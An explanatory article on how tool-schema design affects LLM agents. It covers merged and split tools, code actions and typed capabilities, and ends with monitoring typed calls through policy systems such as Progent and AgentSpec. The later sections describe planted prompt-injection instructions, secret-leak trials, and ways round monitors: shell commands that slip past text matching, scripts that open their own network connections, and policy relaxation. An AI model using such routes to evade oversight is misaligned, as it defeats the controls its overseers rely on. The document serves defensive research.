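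## How the design of a schema changes an agent's behaviour

A developer has to decide whether to enforce a schema and how to divide the agent's possible actions into tools. Two sets of tools that allow the same actions can produce very different success rates.

### One action space, many schemas

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can carry out in its environment. For the email assistant, "send this text to Dana Reyes" is one such action and "delete message 4417" is another. A schema is a notation for these actions, and one action can have many notations. Here are three for the email about the budget meeting:

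```
# Separate tools
send_email(to="dana.reyes@example.com", subject="Budget meeting", body="...")

# One merged tool
email(operation="send", to="dana.reyes@example.com", subject="Budget meeting", body="...")

# Begin, write and commit
begin_send_email()                        # returns the handle "t42"
set_to("t42", "dana.reyes@example.com")
set_subject("t42", "Budget meeting")
set_body("t42", "...")
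commit_send_email("t42")                  # the email goes out here
```

The choice between sending, searching and deleting appears in the tool's name when the tools are separate, and in the `operation` argument when they are merged. A developer can also split the tools further, with one tool per contact, such as `send_email_to_dana_reyes(subject, body)`. In the begin-write-commit version, the model has to copy the handle from the first call's result into every later call.

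Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, make this precise. They call an operation with its argument values a native action, and write $\Omega^*$ for the set of all sequences of native actions. For each schema $S_i$, a decoder translates completed sequences of calls into native actions:

$$D_i : \mathcal{T}_i \to \Omega^*$$

Several call sequences can decode to the same action. For example, an agent can set an email's subject before or after its recipient and send the same email. Schemas are equivalent if they can express the same native actions and so reach the same final states.

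Adding a tool that does new work is a different kind of change from altering a schema's notation. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a telecom agent that looked up a caller and got back three phone lines. In 7 of 30 trials it stopped at the first line, which was the wrong one. An agent with an extra tool that looks up a line directly by its phone number found the right one in all five trials. That agent did better because software had taken over a step, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of notation.

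### Thirty-two versions of the same tools

Liu and colleagues built a simulated environment with 168 operations in twelve domains, such as thermostats, calendars and car navigation. Its 2,748 requests each need between one and six native actions. The researchers then rewrote the tools in nine ways:

| Rewriting | Email example |
|---|---|
| Merge | One `email` tool with an `operation` argument |
| Split | One sending tool per contact |
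| Nest arguments | `to`, `subject` and `body` move inside an `options` object |
| Rename | `send_email` becomes `mail_send_email` or `fn_1748c5` |
| Strip descriptions | Only names and types remain |
| Reorder arguments | `body` comes before `to` |
| Transaction | Begin, write and commit |
| Reference resolution | A lookup turns "Dana Reyes" into a handle, which `send_email` takes instead of an address |
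| Schema discovery | The model must request the list of operations and their arguments before using them |

Different forms of these rewritings gave 31 variants of the original, or native, schema. For each variant, software replayed known correct solutions and checked that they produced the same native actions and final state. About 50,000 checks exposed three bugs in the rewriting code before any model ran, and none afterwards. The checks show that a correct solution exists under every schema, though some schemas give the model less information than others.

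Nine open models ran on all 32 schemas. Two models available only through their vendors' services, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, ran on 13 of them. A run counted as a success only if the agent carried out exactly the required native actions. If a call broke the schema, the environment rejected it with an error message, and the agent could try again.

Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the schema. The newest open models, from the Qwen3.5 family, were the most robust. The two closed models' success rates each varied by 32 percentage points, and were lowest with schemas that showed the tools of all twelve domains at once.

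### Merging, splitting and multi-call protocols

Merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered the open models' scores by a median of 19 points, according to the paper's summary (its table of individual models gives 17). The drop varied widely between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77% to 7%, while Qwen2.5-32B lost one point.

The models' scores depended heavily on how the merged tool took its arguments. The flat form gives each operation its own prefixed fields, such as `send::to`. The nested form uses one `arguments` object for all operations, and the union form uses a separate object for each operation. Gemma-4-12B scored zero with the flat form and 76% with the union form. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% with the flat form and 20% with the nested form.

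A likely cause of this is that the nested form, as the paper prints it, doesn't show which arguments belong to which operation. The schemas allow the same actions, but with the nested form the model has to work out that pairing itself. The length of the definitions doesn't explain the result, because the nested schemas were the shortest.

A flat merged tool also gives the decoder less to enforce. Its only required field is `operation`, so a call that omits the recipient of an email still satisfies the schema, and a separate validator has to catch the error. The flat tools averaged 34 top-level fields, nearly all optional, which exceeds the number of optional fields that Anthropic's strict mode accepts.

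If a developer does merge tools, related operations should go together. Liu and colleagues divided the 168 operations among twelve merged tools, either by domain or at random. When the tools had neutral names, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60% with the domain grouping and 14% with the random one. Giving the domain-grouped tools meaningful names made little further difference for most models.

Splitting tools largely preserved performance, even with more than ten times the original number. This seems at odds with OpenAI's advice to aim for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, which OpenAI calls a soft suggestion. How easily a model can tell the tools apart may matter more than how many there are, and split tools have names that show how they differ. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the tools of a deployed model,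 Qwen3.5-9B, without changing what the tools did. Extra tools with overlapping descriptions caused most of the drop in performance.

Changing the wording or layout of a single tool had little effect on most models. Nesting a tool's arguments, removing its description or reordering its fields changed no model's score by more than 4 points. Meaningless names cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54% to 27%, but changed every other model's score by at most 3 points. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that renaming tools usually helps small models more than large ones.

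Multi-call protocols were the hardest for most older models. Their completion rates were often close to zero on tasks that required transactions or schema discovery, though Qwen2.5-32B still completed 77% of the transaction tasks. The Qwen3.5 models handled both. Reference resolution was easier, and models that followed the protocol did at least as well as with the native tools. In a separate test, however, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 86 points lower when it had to find an entity through three lookups instead of one.

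Testing calls one at a time would miss some of these problems. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol on 97% of simple, isolated instructions but completed only 28% of the real tasks. A trial on about a hundred of the intended tasks predicted the ranking of schemas better (rank correlation 0.81) than isolated instructions did (0.57).

### The same rewritings on existing benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) and three other existing benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, AutomationBench uses tools for automating office work, and MCP-Atlas uses tools from servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The table gives Qwen3.5-27B's native scores out of 100 and the change under each variant.

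| Schema | Airline | Shop | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 78 | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| Fully merged | −16 | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
| One merged tool per class | −2 | −10 | −41 | −29 | −40 |
| Fully split | 0 | +3 | −1 | −7 | −6 |
| Transaction | −10 | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |

Again, merging tools did far more harm than splitting them. The exception was splitting a tool by ranges of a number, which lowered the score on AutomationBench by 23 points. Removing descriptions also lowered the score on BFCL by 23 points, because its tools depend on them.

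These losses are probably larger than they would be in a deployed agent. The software that translated the calls dropped invalid ones without an error message or a retry, so the model could not correct them. That may be why merging cut Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73 to 6 on BFCL but barely lowered it in the simulated environment, where the model did get error messages. The airline results are also noisy because they come from only 50 tasks.

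### Explicit and silent failures

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed runs into seven types. Four are explicit, meaning that they show up as errors or misrouted calls:

- The agent loops until it reaches the turn limit.
- It breaks the transaction protocol, for example by never committing.
- It makes a call the schema doesn't allow and fails to recover.
- It uses a merged tool from the wrong group.

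The other three raise no error: the agent skips a required action, does too much, or supplies a wrong value. For example, the email assistant might send Dana Reyes the message twice.

The schema influenced which type of failure occurred. Fully merged tools mostly led to rejected calls from which the agent did not recover, and transactions led to broken handles. Schema discovery led to wrong arguments that raised no error, which makes it the most worrying of the three designs for an agent whose mistakes are hard to undo.

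Many of the rejected calls specified the right action in the wrong form. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, kept calling the original tools by name after they had been merged. When the researchers let the environment carry out such calls, the model regained 69 of the 70 points it had lost to merging. The two Qwen3.5 models made almost no errors of this kind.

The counts of silent failures are probably too low, because software gave each failed run only the first label whose rule applied, and a run labelled as a rejected call may also have sent a wrong value earlier. The labels are also approximate: on a sample of failures, they matched the majority label from three language models in 77% of the cases where a comparison was possible.

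Explicit failures are easier to repair because software can detect them. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, changing the tools made Qwen3.5-9B fail 22 tasks on one benchmark and 45 on another that it had previously solved. A validator could detect the fault in 20 of the 22 and all 45. Showing the model its validation errors and asking for a corrected call fixed 19 and 33 tasks respectively, while rerunning the same prompt helped little. But among all the tasks that failed with the changed tools, including those the model could not do before, the validator found no error in 22 of 85 on the first benchmark and 11 of 84 on the second. Each task needed only one call, so these results give little idea of how often an agent silently skips or repeats a step in a longer job.

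Agents are poor at noticing silent errors. *Accepted but Wrong* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible but wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

### Training an agent to cope with other schemas

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B. The simplest was a sentence in the prompt explaining the variant's calling convention. Another used constrained decoding to force the first call to be valid. They also trained the model on 2,000 requests, using either the native schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas, including the merged and multi-call ones. Supervised training taught the model to imitate correct call sequences. In reinforcement learning, the model made its own attempts and was rewarded for carrying out the right actions. The table shows changes in points from the untrained model.

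| Schema | Untrained | Instruction | Forced first call | Supervised, native | Supervised, mixed | Reinforcement, native | Reinforcement, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77% | – | 0 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +28 | +29 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Fully split | 76% | 0 | 0 | +5 | −6 | +6 | +5 |
| Transaction | 28% | +6 | −11 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77% | +3 | +7 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
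| Schema discovery | 7% | +45 | +2 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Forcing a valid first call raised success on the merged schema by 29 points, about as much as the one-sentence instruction did. The constraint blocked the original tool names, so the model had to use the merged tool. On the transaction schema, the same constraint lowered success by 11 points. There was little reason to expect a benefit there, since a grammar for a single call can't enforce the order of five calls, but the paper doesn't explain why success fell. The constraint may have stopped the model from writing a plan before its first call.

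Supervised training on the mixture of schemas corrected the agent's poor performance on the hard schemas but made it somewhat worse on the easy ones, and the results varied a good deal between runs. Reinforcement learning on the mixture avoided that decline in the simulated environment. Neither method improved performance on the hard schemas much when the training data contained only the native schema.

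The environment's strictness during training also mattered. In one set of runs, the researchers trained the model only on transactions and then tested it on schema discovery. It scored 49% when the training environment had rejected invalid calls, with or without an explanation, and 8% when the environment had executed them. These are single runs, but they lend some support to Ronacher's suspicion that tolerant training environments make models careless about schemas.

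The gains did not extend to unfamiliar designs. Supervised training on seven schema changes raised scores by 8.8 points on new combinations of those changes but lowered them by 2.4 points on new kinds of change. On the existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning on a mixture of schemas raised scores by an average of 3 points for schemas in the mixture and 0.3 points for others. The native score on MCP-Atlas fell by 10 points.

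Training on a single schema can make an agent less adaptable. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on thirteen tools for simulated household chores, then merged the tools into five with an `action` argument. With one-line tool descriptions, one version of the trained model completed 2.7% of the tasks, while the untrained model completed 13.5%. Another version's score fell by 48 points, and 81% of its calls had an invalid format, often with invented names such as `GoTo`. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), trained agents made similar errors when they kept calling a tool by its old name.

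The loss shrank to 17 points when Kim and colleagues trained and tested the model with detailed tool descriptions and more information about its current situation. Almost all of its calls then had a valid format, but about a third of those could not be carried out at that moment, such as a call to put down an object the agent was not holding.

### Tool boundaries and oversight

None of these experiments measured oversight, so this is an inference from their results. If a choice has a small, fixed set of options, giving each option its own tool means the tool's name shows which one the agent chose, usually with little loss of reliability. A developer could then let the assistant call `search_email` freely, require approval for `send_email` and leave out `delete_email`. A permission system can enforce the same policy on a single tool that combines these operations, but only if it checks the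 `operation` argument in each call.

GitHub, a site for hosting code, merged six tools for reading proposed code changes into one with a `method` argument, and also merged its tools for creating, updating and deleting labels (GitHub, 2025). It expected this to make configurations leaner and help the model reason more clearly. In April 2026 a developer on the project proposed twenty single-purpose tools as an alternative to several of the merged ones (mattdholloway, 2026, *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets*). With a merged tool, users could not allow an agent to create an issue, an entry in a project's task list, without also allowing it to edit existing ones.

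Anthropic recommends merging tools, arguing that fewer tools make selection less ambiguous. Liu and colleagues did not test Claude, so the advice may be right for Anthropic's models. Splitting also has limits. An assistant can have a separate sending tool for each of three contacts, but not for each of three thousand, and splitting doesn't expose what is in the body of an email.

Developers often adopt multi-step protocols so that someone can audit or validate an action before it takes effect. With a weaker model, the protocol may become a major source of failure. The application can often run the protocol instead. For example, the model makes one call to `send_email`, and ordinary code opens a record, asks for approval and commits. This keeps the audit trail without relying on the model to pass a handle through five calls. It also follows OpenAI's more general advice to combine functions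 that always run in sequence.

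## Code and shell commands as actions

A developer can combine a sequence of steps into one tool only if the sequence is known in advance. With a code action, the model writes the sequence itself, as a program that calls the tools as functions.

### One task in two notations

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to chase anyone who hasn't answered the invitation to Thursday's budget meeting. There are three invitees, and only Luis Ortega hasn't replied. With JSON tool calls, the assistant makes five:

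```
{"name": "get_invitees", "input": {"event": "Thursday budget meeting"}}
{"name": "get_reply", "input": {"person": "dana.reyes@example.com"}}
{"name": "get_reply", "input": {"person": "luis.ortega@example.com"}}
{"name": "get_reply", "input": {"person": "mei.tan@example.com"}}
{"name": "send_email", "input": {"to": "luis.ortega@example.com", "subject": "Budget meeting", "body": "Can you come on Thursday at 3 p.m.?"}}
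```

The three `get_reply` calls can go out together, so the model has to run at least three times. Every result enters the prompt, and the model copies Luis's address from there into the last call. The same task as a script takes one turn:

```python
for person in get_invitees("Thursday budget meeting"):
    if get_reply(person) == "none":
        send_email(person, "Budget meeting", "Can you come on Thursday at 3 p.m.?")
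```

The script would be the same length for three hundred invitees. It uses the variable `person` to pass each address from one function to the next, and the replies enter the prompt only if the script prints them.

The drawback is that the model writes the whole script before seeing any result. If `get_reply` returns `"no response"` instead of `"none"`, the script finishes without an error and emails nobody. An agent making JSON calls would have read the reply and probably understood it.

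### CodeAct

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) called this approach CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. At each turn the model writes Python, an interpreter runs it, and the output or error message becomes the next observation. They expected it to work because models' training data includes a great deal of code, and because Python has loops, variables and thousands of existing packages.

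"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested 17 models with tool calls in several formats, including Python and JSON. Its two experiments help to separate familiarity with code from the ability to combine tools. In the first, each task needed only one call, so loops and variables couldn't help. In the second, 82 tasks typically needed several tools, and the agent had at most ten turns. A preview version of GPT-4 was the strongest model on the second set. It got 76.7% of the single calls right in Python and 82.7% in JSON. On the multi-tool tasks, it succeeded 74.4% of the time with Python and 52.4% with JSON, and needed an average of 5.5 turns with Python and 7.6 with JSON. Because the model did worse with Python on single calls, Python's advantage on the second set came from combining tools, not from being easier for the model to write.

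Python had the best or joint-best success rate with 12 of the 17 models. Several of those results are weak evidence, because no open model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format. Claude Instant did better with JSON (31.7%) than with Python (20.7%). The JSON condition also used a layout described in the prompt, not the native tool calling that vendors now train models to use.

### Anthropic's case for scripts

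By 2025 much of the argument was about token use. An agent can reach thousands of tools through MCP, and Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* argues that the tools' definitions and results take up too much of the prompt. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting into a customer record, the transcript goes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens.

Anthropic's remedy is to present each tool as a file of code. The agent looks through the folders, reads the definitions it needs and writes a program that calls the tools. In Anthropic's example, this cuts token usage from 150,000 to 2,000. The example is only an illustration, without a benchmark or accuracy figure to support it. Some of the saving comes from loading definitions on demand, which an agent that makes JSON calls can also do, for instance with OpenAI's tool search.

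Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents the product that followed and reports more useful measurements. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, scripts cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores were also unchanged, but the cost rose by about 8%. Starting a container and writing a script adds a fixed overhead, which the savings outweigh only if there are many items to loop over or large results to filter.

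Accuracy improved when the agent used code to filter web pages before reading them. In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 33.3% to 46.6% on BrowseComp, which tests agents on facts chosen to be hard to find online, and Opus 4.6 rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Input tokens fell by 24% on average across two benchmarks, but price-weighted token use rose for Opus. Anthropic notes that the cost depends on how much filtering code the model writes. Accuracy probably rose because the models had less irrelevant text to read, rather than because they wrote calls more accurately.

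### Newer comparisons

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared native JSON calls with Python scripts on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, using 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scripts imported typed stubs, which are small Python functions whose signatures come from the tools' schemas. Scripts matched or beat JSON with 11 of the models, but JSON had a slightly higher average across all 14 (78.6% versus 77.0%).

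The two results differ because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each lost 19 to 27 points with scripts. Without those three, the averages are 82.3% for scripts and 78.0% for JSON. All three wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break, so scripts longer than one line crashed. Patel and colleagues interpret this as a capability gap, since other models handled the same prompt. The wrapper may also have contributed, because the models had to put a program inside a quoted shell command inside a tool call, and line breaks need different treatment at each layer.

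OpenAI's custom tools remove one of those layers by accepting a raw string instead of a JSON object, so the model can send a Python program as is. Patel and colleagues did not test these tools.

The test also leaves out the main advantage of scripts, which is using one call's result in another, because the stubs only return their own arguments. When a task required the circumference of a circle as the side of a square, the model's script called the circumference function and then calculated the value itself with `2 * math.pi * 7`. The test is more informative about how many calls a model can make at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 JSON calls at once without dropping any, but at 100 it failed every task, while its scripts still made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in JSON too.

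*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used tools that return real data. Three open models worked in a simulated company with 42 tools for areas such as billing, logs and customer records, and software checked the simulation's final state. In the script condition, the agent searched for tools and received stubs with handwritten notes on what each function returns. Rai later removed the notes.

| Model | JSON calls | Scripts | Scripts, no notes on results | Tokens per task, JSON | Tokens per task, scripts |
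|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Without the notes, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with scripts than with JSON calls. As with `"none"` in the email script, the model had to write code to handle a result whose form it hadn't seen. This also makes older comparisons hard to interpret, because if the experimenters didn't describe the return values, the results may reflect that omission.

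The JSON agents in this table had all 42 definitions in their prompts, so the token figures mix the effect of scripts with the effect of searching for tools. Rai also ran a fairer comparison, in which a small model chose the tools for both kinds of agent. The script agents still scored higher with all three models (98.3% against 82.4% for Qwen, for example) and used less than 40% of the tokens that the JSON agents used, though they could fall back on JSON calls when a script failed. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. Once Rai allowed for that, the scripts' advantage on a combined measure of success, tokens and time was statistically significant only for Qwen.

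There is less evidence on shell commands. *CaveAgent* (2026) compares its own Python runtime with JSON calls and with a bash shell that stores results in files, using DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Coder. Success rates ranged from 83% to 100% with Python, 62% to 98% with the shell and 48% to 94.6% with JSON. Each model had a single run. On finance tasks with Gemini, the shell used about twice as many prompt tokens as the Python runtime, mostly because each model call included about 2,400 tokens of instructions on saving and loading data, so shorter instructions would narrow the gap.

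### What a program's text does not reveal

A JSON call contains the values its function will receive, but a program's effects can depend on data that its text doesn't contain:

```python
rule = load_rules()["newsletters"]
for message in search_email("newsletter"):
    TOOLS[rule["action"]](message)
```

This program may archive the newsletters or delete them, depending on a stored setting, so reading the code more carefully doesn't reveal which it will do. More generally, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. An automatic checker that always gives an answer must therefore reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones.

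Developers can still impose three kinds of control, which act at different times:

| Control | When it acts | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar for Python | While the model writes | A missing bracket | `delete_email(message)` |
| Type checker | Before the program runs | A number where an address belongs | The wrong Dana's address |
| Restricted interpreter | While the program runs | Opening a file, if no approved function does so | Misuse of an approved function |

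OpenAI lets developers attach a grammar to a custom tool, either as a regular expression or in the notation of Lark, a parsing library. A grammar for the whole of Python would guarantee valid syntax and leave the program's possible effects almost untouched. A grammar for a very small language can do more. For example, this one permits a search or the archiving of one message:

```
^(search [a-z]{1,20}|archive [0-9]{1,6})$
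```

The model can't write a deletion because the language has no delete command. But it also has no loops or variables, so it lacks the benefits of code. OpenAI's service may reject a grammar that is too complex.

Type-constrained code generation tries to extend the token mask from syntax to types. The mask would allow a token only if some continuation gives a program that the type checker accepts. This is difficult because an expression of the wrong type may still become the right one. In TypeScript, if a function takes a string and the model has just written `count`, a number, the engine can't block it, because `count.toString()` would be correct. The engine has to work out which types the expression could have once it is complete. The constraints that Maninger and colleagues generated for web services are a narrower version of the idea. Even a perfect type mask guarantees only what the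 types express, and an ordinary type system accepts code that deletes an email as well as code that sends one.

A restricted interpreter can limit a program's effects without predicting what the program will do, because it runs a language in which the approved functions are the only way to affect anything outside the program. Every run produces a finite sequence of calls that those functions accept. If `delete_email` isn't among the functions, no program can delete an email, however obscure its code. The restriction doesn't determine which of the accepted calls a program will make, or in what order.

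Full Python is hard to restrict from within because programs can inspect and modify the language's internals. Developers often rely on isolation instead, as they do for the command line.

### Tracking permissions through types

A type system can specify more about a program's effects if its types include permissions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, TACIT, built on the programming language Scala 3. The agent submits a Scala program, which TACIT runs only if it compiles.

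Permissions in TACIT are capabilities, which are objects that a program must hold in order to do something, such as reading a folder or contacting a website. Scala's compiler records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. A function that uses none is pure, so it can compute a result but can't write a file or send a message. TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`, whose `map` method applies only pure functions to the contents. Adapted to email, it works like this:

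```scala
val contract = readClassified("contract.txt")
contract.map(text => text.toUpperCase)                        // compiles
contract.map(text => { mail.send(stranger, text); text })    // does not compile
```

The last line fails because the function uses `mail`, even if the program has permission to send email elsewhere. If the agent prints the contract, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user's own screen shows the text. A separate trusted model can summarise the contract, but the summary stays in the wrapper. The compiler is deliberately cautious, as Rice's theorem requires, so it would also reject a harmless program that sent the contract to its owner.

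Agents must also write code in a "safe mode" that forbids type casts and reflection, since either could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model, each with a request or planted instruction designed to extract secrets from a software project. With secrets stored as ordinary strings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked them in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With the wrapper, neither model leaked any secrets. The types rule out this kind of leak, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works.

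Models have few examples of this kind of Scala to learn from, so it was less certain that they could write such programs. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with typed Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax's score fell slightly, from 43.3% to 41.7%. At most 8% of the τ²-bench programs needed another attempt to compile.

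The guarantee has gaps. A program can leak a bit of information by taking longer when a secret has a certain value. Once the agent starts an external command, the types no longer apply, and only a list of permitted commands limits the agent. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, instead tracks the origin of data while a program runs.

### Whether code makes typed tools obsolete

Some developers have largely stopped using typed tools for programming. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) reports that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds that command-line programs and software libraries do the same jobs more effectively.

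The experiments are better evidence for giving up JSON notation than for giving up types. Patel and colleagues' scripts called functions with typed arguments, and Rai's weaker models needed more information about types than a tool's input schema provides. Structured actions can also help coding agents. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives them actions that refer to parts of a program's structure. Compared with the agents' usual interface, these actions cut token use by 12% to 38% for most models, though two models used more. GPT-5 solved more tasks at 19.5% lower cost.

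A script can also call each function through a typed interface. In Anthropic's implementation, the script runs in a container and pauses when it reaches a call such as `send_email(person, ...)`. The developer's application receives an ordinary structured call with the function's name, its arguments and a label identifying the script. The application can validate the call, refuse it or carry it out, and then return a result so the script can continue.

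By that point, `person` has become an actual address, so the validator checks the value the tool will use. A token mask couldn't do this, because the model wrote only a variable name. Anthropic doesn't support strict mode for tools called from scripts, so a developer who had relied on strict mode and removed the validator would lose the closed list of recipients on switching to scripts.

The boundary protects only the actions that go through it. If the script can open its own network connection, it can send mail without calling `send_email`. The one-string shell tool has the same weakness. Anthropic warns that running the model's code directly in the developer's application, the simplest alternative to its service, means running untrusted code outside a sandbox.

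Checking each call separately also misses problems with the run as a whole. A script may send forty valid emails when the user wanted one, so the application needs limits that cover the entire script. Human approval can also lead to duplicate actions, because Claude's code stops waiting for a result after about four minutes and Claude typically retries the call. If a person approves the first request late and then approves the retry, the same email could go out twice. Rerunning a script that crashed after its nineteenth email also repeats the first nineteen, unless the program or the tool records what it has already sent.

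## Whether typed calls are easier to monitor

When a script pauses at a call to `send_email`, a monitor can read the actual address before the email goes out. If the agent had written a sentence or a shell command, the monitor would first have to work out what the agent was about to do. Typed calls should therefore make oversight more accurate if the values in a call show whether the action is acceptable.

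### What the argument assumes

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give a compact version of the argument. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and a call has a name and typed arguments, whereas the agent's reasoning is unstructured text. That makes the call a natural place to enforce rules. The argument needs four premises:

- A typed call separates the act from the surrounding prose.
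- A monitor can read the call's fields without interpreting them.
- Developers can write rules over those fields.
- The fields contain what makes an act harmful.

Native tool calls separate actions from prose, so a monitor does not have to guess whether "I'll let Dana know" is an action or a remark. But prose can do harm without any call, such as when an assistant tells its user that a fraudulent invoice is genuine. Progent does not cover such attacks.

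A monitor can also read a recipient, an amount or a fixed choice without interpretation, as long as it receives the same parsed call as the executor. Developers can then write exact rules about those values. If a field holds a shell command, the monitor still has to interpret the command, and developers can't write the same kind of exact rules about it.

The premise about harm is the weakest, because a free-string field such as `body` has the same type whether it holds a meeting time or a password.

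Harm can also build up over several calls that each look harmless. For example, an assistant might search the inbox for a password-reset email, open it and reply to a client. Each call is ordinary, but their order and content make the sequence a leak, and a monitor that checks each call separately has little evidence of it.

Low-level actions are typed but almost empty of meaning. An agent that operates a screen might produce this call:

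```json
{"action": "click", "x": 412, "y": 305}
```

When an agent clicks by screen coordinates, the fields of the call are exact, but a monitor would need the screenshot to know whether the button at that position is "Archive" or "Delete". Shi and colleagues leave such agents out of Progent's scope and suggest limiting clicks to a region of the screen as future work. Such a rule would need updating whenever the layout changed.

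### One policy on a field and on a command

Suppose the user's employer allows the email assistant to write only to Dana Reyes and Luis Ortega. In a notation close to Progent's, the policy is one line:

```
allow send_email when { to in ["dana.reyes@example.com", "luis.ortega@example.com"] }
```

Software compares the whole value of `to` with the list of allowed recipients. It blocks the bare word "Dana", Dana Cole and a stranger, and it makes no mistakes about whether a recipient is on the list.

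Now suppose the assistant sends mail from a command line:

```
mail -s "Budget meeting" dana.reyes@example.com < note.txt
```

A simple text match could require any command that starts with `mail` to contain a permitted address, and let other commands through. It makes errors in both directions:

| Command | Text match | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `mail -s "Budget" dana.reyes@example.com stranger@example.net < note.txt` | Allows | The stranger gets a copy |
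| `python3 notify.py` | Allows | The script may email anyone |
| `mail -s "Budget" "$(cat chair.txt)" < note.txt` | Blocks | The email goes to the address in the file, which may be Dana Reyes's |

A developer could tighten the match to accept only one exact pattern, with a permitted address in one place and plain text everywhere else. The match would then be as precise as the field rule, but the command line would become a `send_email` tool with an awkward syntax, and the agent would lose everything else the shell can do.

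The exact rule on `to` ignores `body`, so it treats a meeting update, a password and a request to approve a payment the same way if they all go to Dana Reyes. The developer could add a rule that blocks messages containing the word "password", but that rule would block "I forgot my password, can you reset it?" and allow a password sent without that word. Deciding whether a message is acceptable takes interpretation, as it does with a shell command, but the typed call confines that problem to one or two fields.

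### Rules over tool names and arguments

A fixed list doesn't identify which Dana the user meant if both are on it. Progent addresses this with a separate policy for each task. Before the agent sees any untrusted text, a language model reads the user's request and drafts rules for the calls the task needs. For the budget meeting, it might allow a search of the contacts and an email to Dana Reyes. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

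The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ is a narrowing when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether a proposed rule change only narrows what the agent may do. Progent applies narrowing changes automatically and asks for approval of any others. A planted email might persuade the model to propose a rule that allows mail to a stranger, but the solver would classify the change as an expansion, so Progent would ask for approval. The solver can do this because the rules are simple conditions on typed values.

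Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, and on ASB, a similar benchmark. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks on both benchmarks with Progent as without it. In these runs, the software approved every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and 6% of updates needed approval.

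These figures measure resistance to particular attacks more directly than they measure monitorability, but one comparison is relevant to the value of fields. An older defence tested on AgentDojo, which removed whole tools and ignored their arguments, let more attacks through than Progent and also prevented more useful work, because a tool's name alone is often not enough to tell a good call from a bad one.

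Progent can't stop harm done through calls that a task requires, such as when a planted review persuades an agent to choose one product over another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text may lead the update step to relax those policies. The solver protects against this relaxation only if someone examines the expansions before approving them.

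Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a rule language for agents in general. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. Adapted to email, a rule looks like this:

```
rule @check_recipient
trigger send_email
check !is_known_contact
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a set action or having the model reconsider. In the rules for a simulated household robot, the events are typed actions such as `pour`, and a condition can test whether the target can safely get wet. Without the rules, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in up to 78.6% of cases, depending on the kind of hazard. With them, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

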